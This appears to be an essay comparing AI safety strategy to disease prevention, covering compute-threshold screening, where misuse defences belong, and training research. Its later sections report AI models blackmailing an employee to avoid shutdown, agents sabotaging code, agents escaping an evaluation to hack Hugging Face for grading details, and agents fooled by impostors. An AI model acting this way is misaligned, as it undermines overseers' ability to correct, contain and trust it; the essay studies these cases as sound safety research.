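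If the individuals are users, a model with hundreds of millions of them is a shared exposure, like the water supply in Marmot's villages, and fixing it lowers the risk for them all. Parikh and colleagues note that a single update can change what millions of people are exposed to, wherever they live. Aligning a single popular chatbot is then a population measure. The high-risk strategy would be to find the users most likely to come to harm, such as teenagers in a mental health crisis, and help them individually.

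*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It relies on figures from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, about how its successive models handled difficult test conversations. These suggest that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, and about 8% by the end of that year. But conversations about suicide or self-harm grew from roughly 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, so the number of bad responses still rose, from 2.4 million to 4 million. At the 2024 rate, there would have been 7.2 million bad responses in 2025, so on these figures better models prevented about 3.2 million.

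That estimate is crude because it applies one company's figures to every chatbot, difficult test conversations may exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary ones, and a bad response does not necessarily cause an injury. But the pattern fits a population measure, including the prevention paradox. Only about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had such a conversation in a given week, so most users would not have noticed any benefit.

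Whether we treat models or users as the individuals also affects which model to work on first. Someone who focuses on models will start with the most dangerous one, even if only a few hundred biologists use it, while someone who focuses on users will start with the most popular one, even if its faults are mild. I suspect much of the disagreement about where per-model work belongs in Rose's scheme comes from people having different harms in mind.

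The comparison with disease prevention can treat either users or AI models as the patients. The first version suits harms to users themselves, such as bad medical advice, and the second suits damage that one very capable system could do to people who have never used it. Neither suits misuse well, because a fraudster harms someone else, whereas the risk from a man's high cholesterol falls on the man himself.

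Thompson stressed, in discussing the prevention paradox, that burdens and benefits fall on the same people. But when an AI model refuses a chemist's legitimate question, the chemist bears the burden of a safeguard that protects strangers. John's point that we have a special reason to help those in the greatest danger still applies to vulnerable users, but nobody has a duty to fix a dangerous model, since its developer can withdraw it instead.

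### Screening models for danger

A high-risk strategy for models needs a way to find the dangerous ones. The easiest method is to look at training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. Dangerous-capability tests are slower but more direct. Testers check whether a finished model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen.

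Rules for flagging dangerous AI models, such as a compute threshold, are screening tests. Epidemiologists judge such tests by their sensitivity, which here is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and their positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that are dangerous. A regulator who wants to miss fewer dangerous models can lower the compute threshold, but will usually flag more harmless ones too.

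In an invented example, 25 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A high compute threshold flags 15 of the dangerous models and 45 harmless ones. A lower threshold flags 20 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones. Every flagged model then takes a capability test, which detects 80% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly classifies one in 15 of the harmless ones as dangerous.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
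|---|---|---|
| Models flagged by compute | 60 | 200 |
| Sensitivity of compute alone | 60% | 80% |
| Predictive value of compute alone | 25% | 10% |
| Models still flagged after the capability test | 15 | 28 |
| Sensitivity of both steps together | 48% | 64% |
| Predictive value of both steps together | 80% | 57% |

The second test greatly improves the predictive value, but it can't catch dangerous models below the compute threshold, because nobody tests them. With the high threshold, 13 of the 25 dangerous models fall below it. Predictive value also depends on how rare dangerous models are. If only five of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the high threshold would flag three of them along with about 46 harmless models. Its predictive value would fall from 25% to 6%, even though it would be just as good at separating dangerous models from harmless ones.

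Whether a low predictive value matters depends on what happens to a flagged model. If the developer only has to run a few inexpensive tests, finding five additional dangerous models may justify the lower threshold's 135 extra false alarms. If the developer has to meet expensive legal duties for years, it may not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a cheap first filter to decide who deserves closer scrutiny. It lists as one weakness that compute doesn't reflect how widely people adopt a model. A compute threshold therefore screens for dangerous models largely without measuring the size of the exposed population.

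Counting users would address this, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off. Regulators can measure compute reliably, though it may be a poor proxy for risk. Statistics on use may track risk well but are hard to collect. The paper finds no consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some support well-designed thresholds, some would combine them with other measures, and some would avoid them.

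### The thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A US federal reporting rule used the same figure, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as revoked. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most capable models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

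There is now good reason to doubt that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is sensitive enough. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some used considerably less compute than the threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish credited much recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

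The statement covers only most of the year's Claude models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the largest ones may still have exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. This limits how much we can infer about any one model. The threshold is still unreliable as a test of each model, because a screen that flags only a developer's largest models can miss others near the frontier.

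A lower threshold would produce more false alarms. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that leading models use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, weaken that comparison, but the concern about the burden on smaller developers remains. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes Anthropic's support for the change somewhat more credible.

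The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. It forecast 103 to 306 above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the higher one. These forecasts rest partly on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which McCandlish says have been too high for Claude, but the underlying database also leaves out many less notable models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

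Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. It would keep a regulator's workload steady, but I don't think it would identify dangerous models well. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold would rise while the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell.

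Another weakness of all these thresholds is that they count the compute used in training but ignore inference, the compute used each time the model runs. Ansari gives the example of a capability that might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one attempt, but only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. Simply lowering the thresholds isn't an attractive solution. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns with the compute used for ordinary work, such as transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, and concluded that limits low enough to block attacks with small models would disrupt many harmless uses.

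Measures other than compute can also miss progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pretraining loss helps forecast a model's strength at that point, but it does not reflect the later stage, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

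Even accurate screening prevents disease only if effective treatment follows. The Danish diabetes programme found people with high cardiovascular risk, but got only about one in ten of those with abnormal blood fats to their cholesterol target. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to disclose how they manage risk. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law lets companies design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. This may produce better evidence for later rules, but it is closer to keeping medical records than to treatment. In November 2026 California proposed stronger measures. These include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

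### A thousand small risks and five large ones

Rose's table of Down's syndrome births showed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. The same can be true of AI systems, but only if they fail independently.

Suppose that each of a thousand systems has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that one system's failure makes no other failure more likely. Each system gets through the year safely with probability 0.9999. All thousand do so with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.905. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

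1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Now take five systems, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Each of the five systems is a hundred times as dangerous as each of the thousand, but the thousand together are about twice as dangerous as the five together. The total risk from both groups is about 14%. A high-risk strategy that made the five completely safe would leave a risk of 9.5%. A population strategy that halved the risk of every system would leave about 7.2%, so it would do better here.

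But suppose the thousand systems are copies of one model and always fail together. Their joint chance of causing a catastrophe then falls to 0.01%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the five. Making those five safe would reduce the total from about 4.9% to 0.01%, while halving every system's risk would leave about 2.5%. Making the five safe is now the better strategy, even though each system's own risk is unchanged.

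Real systems probably fall between these extremes. If the thousand were ten groups of a hundred identical copies, and the groups failed independently, the chance would be about 0.1%. Correlation between failures can change the chance a lot, and testing one system at a time won't reveal that correlation.

Using copies does not reduce the expected number of failures, which is 0.1 a year in both cases. Independent systems usually fail one at a time, while the copies are very unlikely to fail in any given year but would all fail at once. The copies are preferable if a single failure is already as bad as things can get, and may be much worse if society could cope with one hospital's system failing but not with all of them failing on the same day.

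Probabilities this small are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the situations the system will actually meet. Nobody can run that experiment for a catastrophe. When the risk from a single system is small, estimates of it will often be guesses, even though the total risk depends heavily on it.

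### Where AI differs from disease

The comparison is weaker where people can adapt to a safeguard. Publishing a treatment threshold for cholesterol doesn't make a patient's cholesterol fall just below it, but Ansari describes four ways a developer can get around a compute threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components from other models, expand an existing model, or use more compute at inference. Similarly, a criminal who can't use one model can try another.

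Estimates of how many deaths would be prevented if nobody smoked assume that other causes of lung cancer won't take smoking's place. An attacker who is blocked from using one method may switch to another, which weakens similar calculations for both AI strategies. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run, which are ecosystem interventions. Fifteen already had commercial technology, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Antibiotic resistance is a closer comparison than heart disease because bacteria adapt to treatment, although they can't plan ahead as attackers can.

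Screening can also get worse when nobody is trying to evade it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written abstracts and found that they weaken as new language models replace the ones they were built to detect. A blood pressure cuff doesn't need redesigning every few months, because the nature of what it measures doesn't change. The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts by mistake. They also tried flagging an abstract if any of 23 detectors did, which should catch more AI text. But if the detectors made their mistakes independently, about 21% of human authors would face a false alarm.

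Another difference is that one AI failure might harm everyone. A heart attack happens to one person, and heart attacks are common enough for researchers to measure whether a programme has reduced them. A health service that finds and successfully treats half of its future patients prevents a great deal of suffering. In the screening example, the high threshold and the capability test together found 12 of 25 dangerous models. Finding about half is much less reassuring if any one of the other 13 could cause a catastrophe. This counts against relying on screening alone, and also against a population measure that lowers the average risk but leaves one extremely dangerous system in operation.

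Unlike high cholesterol, faults can also pass from one model to another. A developer who builds on someone else's model may inherit its weaknesses. People affect each other too. Parikh and colleagues explain that many epidemiological methods assume one person's treatment doesn't alter another person's outcome. Recommendation algorithms break this assumption, because what one person does with an AI system can change what that person's friends see. A trial that compares users with non-users could miss part of the effect, since the non-users have been exposed as well.

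AI is easier to treat than disease in one respect, because a developer can correct a model and replace every copy under its control. Regulators can sometimes stop a whole fleet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after one of its cars killed someone in 2018. It contrasts this with deepfake software, which people had copied thousands of times before any authority was ready to act. Nobody could recall those copies, and the same is true of an open-weight model once it has been released.

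Changing a model everywhere at once also carries the danger Rose saw in mass medication. A developer may improve the average response while making a rare response much worse, and small tests may not detect the decline. An update that reaches hundreds of millions of people needs stronger evidence of safety than the same update offered to a few volunteers.

### What researchers have borrowed from epidemiology

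Some researchers have applied public health's approach to policy and ethics to AI. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit, in *AI Governance* (2024), recommend harm reduction, which means choosing a workable measure that reduces harm over an ideal one that may never happen. On this basis they favour starting with voluntary standards rather than laws, because standards can change as quickly as the technology. The argument about speed is reasonable, but voluntary standards are weakest against developers who don't want to follow them. Wagner and colleagues suggest building the standards into law to give them some force.

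Parikh and colleagues treat AI as an exposure, like air pollution. They compare most existing experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Such an experiment can show that a chatbot changes someone's opinion in an afternoon, but not what years of daily use do to depression or memory. They propose following large groups of people over time and recording how much they use AI, what they use it for and how much they depend on it. Changes in a company's safety filters could serve as natural experiments, because many people's exposure would change at once for reasons unrelated to their health.

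The proposal is a research agenda and doesn't yet establish whether AI harms health. Parikh and colleagues qualify the comparison with pollution because AI can help as well as harm, and moderate use might be good for someone whom heavy use would hurt. The exposure also varies, since two people who use the same chatbot every day may have very different conversations, and the model may change halfway through the study.

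In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) draws a different lesson from disease prevention. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill showed that smoking causes lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. Tempest-Walters suggests that regulators could likewise identify dangerous patterns in AI output without understanding how models work inside. Reliable research on cholesterol was not possible until hundreds of laboratories measured it the same way. Tempest-Walters therefore proposes recording every exchange between a professional and an AI system in eight standard fields, including what the professional asked, what the system recommended, and whether the professional overrode it. A second language model scores whether the recommendation follows the relevant policy and whether evidence supports the reasons given.

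So far this is a concept with a small demonstration. The scoring model gave the same scores when it ran twice on a published set of exchanges, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Nobody has yet tested whether low scores predict harm to patients or customers. Tempest-Walters also acknowledges the main difference from epidemiology, which is that the measuring instrument is the same kind of system as the thing it measures. The scoring model may well share a mistaken belief with the model it scores, a problem that a laboratory test for cholesterol doesn't have.

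The borrowing from disease prevention has gone furthest in incident monitoring. Databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports, so a count can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish these explanations by estimating harm and exposure independently and comparing their trends. They classify the chatbot conversations about suicide as "mitigating" because harm per conversation fell while exposure grew. Their uncertainty analysis gives that label a probability of only 59%, and the label is easy to misread because the total number of bad responses rose.

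Self-driving cars show why a good measure of exposure matters. California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the number of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with incidents in a news-based database and found almost no relation between the two (a correlation of 0.12). The number of incidents in the news stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024. Researchers needed the mileage figures to test whether the cars were becoming safer. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant.

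Most AI systems have no equivalent of the mileage report. SB 53 requires only a handful of developers to report incidents, and only the most serious ones, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. Deliberate attacks are even harder to count, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and nobody reports most failed attempts. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they had to classify both trends as unknown.

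## Is safety a property of the model or of its use?

Compute thresholds and capability tests treat danger as a property of the model. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, we can't say whether a model is safe until we know where and how people will use it.

### The phishing argument

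Their main example is phishing. As with the invoice reminder, a thief and an honest colleague may want the same email. The malicious part of a phishing email is the attachment or the linked web page, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model. A developer could guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because the information it needs isn't in the request. Suppose a model receives a million requests for reminder emails, and 100 of them come from phishers who word their requests exactly as everyone else does. Any rule based on the wording will refuse both groups at the same rate. A rule that refuses 90 of the phishers' requests will also refuse about 900,000 honest ones.

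Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can already find a lot of information online. The harder steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. AI might help with those steps, but most of the questions they asked it would be about ordinary synthetic biology. Similarly, with disinformation, a model that wrote only true statements could still summarise news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

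Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its own rules. But that wouldn't stop a phisher who asks for a polite email, because writing one doesn't break the model's rules.

"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concludes that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For example, a mail scanner can inspect the attachment to a phishing email, which the model that wrote the email never saw. Narayanan and Kapoor would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Since someone can always misuse a model, they want testers to find out what new abilities attackers have gained and warn the people who will have to defend against them. They think outside groups should lead this work, because a developer has little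 to gain from discovering a danger it can't fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for developers in reviewing accounts, which is easier than judging single requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, and a developer reviews an account whose requests are all of a kind that phishers make 10% more often than honest users. One request multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a phisher by only 1.1, but a hundred independent requests multiply them by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which raises the probability from 0.01% to about 58%. Real requests aren't independent, and a phisher can open several accounts, so the actual gain would be smaller.

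Account review happens outside the model, but it protects only one developer's model, so it still counts as per-model alignment as defined earlier. The phishing argument therefore applies only to relying on a model's own judgement of each request, not to all per-model work.

### Exceptions and a reply

The essay's argument is also more limited than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is mainly about misuse, including ordinary misuse such as cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context, and that it is important to train models to refuse requests for it.

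Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject consented, so this case has the same problem as phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the essay, but added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nude images. Refusing all nude images inconveniences honest users fairly little, while refusing all emails would make the model much less useful.

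This correction supports *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a May 2024 reply by Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and O'Keefe considers blanket statements that rule out either kind of intervention unhelpful.

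O'Keefe's position is hard to dispute, but it gives developers little guidance about particular cases. The corrected example suggests a more useful test. We can compare the harm a refusal prevents with the legitimate use it blocks, then ask whether a defence elsewhere would prevent the same harm while blocking less legitimate use.

On that test, the biology example is weaker than the phishing one. Narayanan and Kapoor say a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions for us to be sure it couldn't help a bioterrorist. But a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't provide certainty. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help in making a virus spread more easily, so a developer could refuse those requests and answer most others. Narayanan and Kapoor don't demand certainty from mail scanners, which they praise for having gradually become pretty good.

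Acting on the model also has a practical advantage. A paper on AI risk governance from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute reports the view that intervening during training and release can reduce the risks of many later uses, and that this matters more as those uses multiply. Critics reply that this approach is ineffective and holds back innovation and science.

### Upstream and downstream safety

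Engineers in older industries have long judged a machine's safety in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Nobody could choose the right protection for a humanoid robot by studying the robot alone, because the risks depend on where it is used. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

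Some car industry standards let engineers assess a component without knowing its use. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and they report that covering every possible use was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues also compare the standards of evidence. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while developers report tests in which tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. These figures measure different things, because whether a successful jailbreak leads to injury depends on the context, which upstream tests largely leave out.

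McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of work. A developer would identify general ways in which a model tends to fail, such as performing badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. The engineers of a self-driving car would then work out how that failure could affect their car, for example by asking whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to cause a dangerous manoeuvre. This division of labour is sensible, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to develop a method for translating general failures into specific hazards.

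They would divide regulation in a similar way. A maritime authority understands shipping, so it would judge AI that plans ships' voyages. A national AI regulator would cover direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections. It would also cover failures that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, wants regulators to assess the organisation using a model as well as the model itself. They would ask whether the organisation's incentives favour the public, whether it has the skills and legal safeguards to manage the risks, whether people can challenge its decisions, and whether anyone keeps looking for unexpected effects. Terren criticises the EU's AI Act for putting a multinational with lawyers and auditors in the same risk class as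 a small recruitment firm using an off-the-shelf tool.

That is a reasonable criticism, but Terren's examples don't clearly separate the model from its setting. One is a hiring tool that met technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The tool had learned this from past hiring decisions, so the bias was in the model, and the developer could have tested for it. Better oversight by the employer might also have caught it. The other example is social media algorithms, which are said to spread polarisation because platforms want attention. But the platforms built that aim into the algorithms, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the research on social media's harms as inconclusive and contested.

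### When the danger is the model's own conduct

A phisher can hide a harmful purpose from a model, but misalignment may involve no such person, because the harmful conduct comes from the model itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A mail scanner has no special advantage in detecting such a tendency, but the developer can test the model in thousands of situations and change its training.

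The setting still matters, because a model may misbehave in some situations and behave well in others. Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that nobody has yet proved that models can develop a lasting goal of undermining human control. The sabotage seen in tests may be a strategy that a model adopts only in certain contexts. If so, developers need to know a lot about how people will use a model before they can test it properly.

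A misaligned model may also be dangerous before people start using it. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticises policies that let a company build an AI system, test it, and release it if it passes. One problem is that tests can mislead. In an experiment with simulated evolution, a researcher tried to remove organisms that reproduced too quickly by measuring them in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it.

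A system could also do harm during development. Korzekwa points out that a program doesn't need to be very capable to spread. In 1988 the Morris worm, which had no high-level decision-making, infected an estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours.

AI escaping from tests was mostly a theoretical worry when Korzekwa wrote this, but it happened in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so.

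Narayanan and Kapoor had already extended their argument to misalignment in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a powerful but ordinary technology. They argued that the main defence against misalignment also lies downstream of the model, since better computer security protects against misaligned models as well as criminals. They also expected organisations to try out AI on less important work before trusting it with serious decisions. For example, they expected that if a robot stole paperclips it had been sent to buy, its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

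The Hugging Face incident supports the point about security, because stronger barriers around the evaluation or stronger defences at Hugging Face could have limited what the agents did. But the incident weakens the point about gradual trust, because an evaluation is the kind of early trial that is supposed to reveal bad conduct before it affects anyone else. Security measures also don't correct whatever led the agents to attack. To correct that, the developer has to change how it trains them.

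Kapoor and Narayanan now say their view of such incidents falls between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Many people in AI safety see the incidents primarily as a crisis for alignment.

### Agents with more context

The 2024 essay mostly discusses models that receive one request at a time. Many models now run as agents with access to files, email, other programs and long records of earlier work, so they may have the information that the model in the phishing argument lacks.

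The 2025 essay addresses this by describing a longer attack, in which the attacker scans social media, chooses targets, writes personal messages, and uses stolen passwords to enter accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no step is malicious in itself and that the overall plan exists only in the attacker's code. This is true of the early steps, but using a stolen password is hard to call innocent. And if the attacker gives the whole job to one agent, that agent has the plan. A careful attacker can still divide the work between several models so that none has enough information to refuse. More context therefore helps most against lazy or unskilled attackers, which fits the essay's concession that alignment can create friction for casual attackers.

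Narayanan and Kapoor also object to giving a model more information so that it can judge its user's intentions. They argue that this would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which a program should have access only to what it needs for its task, and create new ways for personal data to leak. The objection is strong for a chatbot that would have to collect private information just to screen its users, but weaker for an agent that already reads the user's email to do its job, since checking that email for signs of fraud requires no further access.

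An agent can also be given false context. The Bau Lab (2026), a university research group, reports that someone contacted an agent through a new channel and pretended to be its owner. The agent had no record of earlier conversations there, and it let the impostor overwrite its files and reassign administrator rights. In another case, an impostor persuaded an agent to send a made-up emergency message to its entire contact list. These individual cases don't show how often agents fail this way, but they do show that a mistaken judgement does more damage when an agent has more access.

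*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes relying on context that is harder to fake. A developer could check a user's identity, employer or government certificate, and then answer a verified biologist's question while refusing the same question from a stranger. This would ease the trade-off in the phishing argument, because the developer would no longer have to treat identical requests the same way. However, a verified user can still lie about the purpose of a request, and the developer can't check people who run their own copies of an open-weight model.

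Kapoor and Narayanan have also become more interested in testing the agents themselves. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they helped write a paper recommending that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Their view on misuse has changed little. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they still prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting models, although they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

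### Where the information is

The best place to prevent a harm depends largely on who has the information needed to recognise it.

| Harm | Where the information is | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | In the request or the image | The developer, by making the model refuse |
| Phishing | In the attachment, the linked page and the account's history | Mail providers and browser makers; the developer, by reviewing accounts |
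| Help with making a pathogen | Partly in the questions, partly in orders for materials | The developer, for the most specific questions; suppliers, for the orders |
| A care robot injuring a resident | In the care home and in the developer's test results | The care home, the robot's engineers and the regulator for that sector |
| An agent attacking a company during a test | In the agent's conduct and the permissions it has | The developer, through training and containment; the company, through its own security |

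Pathogens are the hardest case to classify. A developer may see a worrying series of questions but have no evidence that the user has bought anything, while a DNA supplier may see a suspicious order but have no idea what the customer asked a chatbot. Either could miss a danger that would be obvious from both records, but sharing those records would expose the private questions of many honest scientists.

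## What has work on individual models achieved, and where has it failed?

Developers have made some kinds of misconduct many times rarer in tests by changing how they train their models. They have had more trouble showing that a model that behaves well in a test also behaves well elsewhere.

### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic put leading models into fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes behaved very badly. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its own Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

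In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the scenario the model acted on its own and used tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on the text it was first trained on, which includes plenty of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

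The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct on three tests, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
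| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and did the right thing. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new transcripts while instructing the model to respect rules and be open about its doubts, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses contained the same good decisions, but many also included the reasons for them. Training on these responses reduced the misconduct rate to about 3%.

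The advice data worked best. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model discusses what the user should do. The model itself is never tempted. Although this data looks quite unlike the tests, it achieved the same result as the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

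Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, which covered many situations unlike the three tests. The model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests raised the test scores but did not improve the audit results as much. A developer who trains this way can end up worse informed than before, because the test no longer reveals a problem that is mostly still there.

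Something similar happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because it was also trained on such dilemmas. The scores of Opus 4.5 and its successors are stronger evidence because Anthropic did not train them on those dilemmas.

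The researchers also trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.

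These results bear on a common complaint that alignment comes too late. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares alignment to putting lipstick on a pig. It proposes rewriting the whole body of training text so that a model acquires values along with knowledge, but it reports no experiment. Kutasov and colleagues' findings support part of the complaint, since text resembling the early training data changed the model's behavior. But they added that text after the original pretraining, so a developer can apparently get some of the benefit without starting again.

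The study acknowledges that it mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and it does not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

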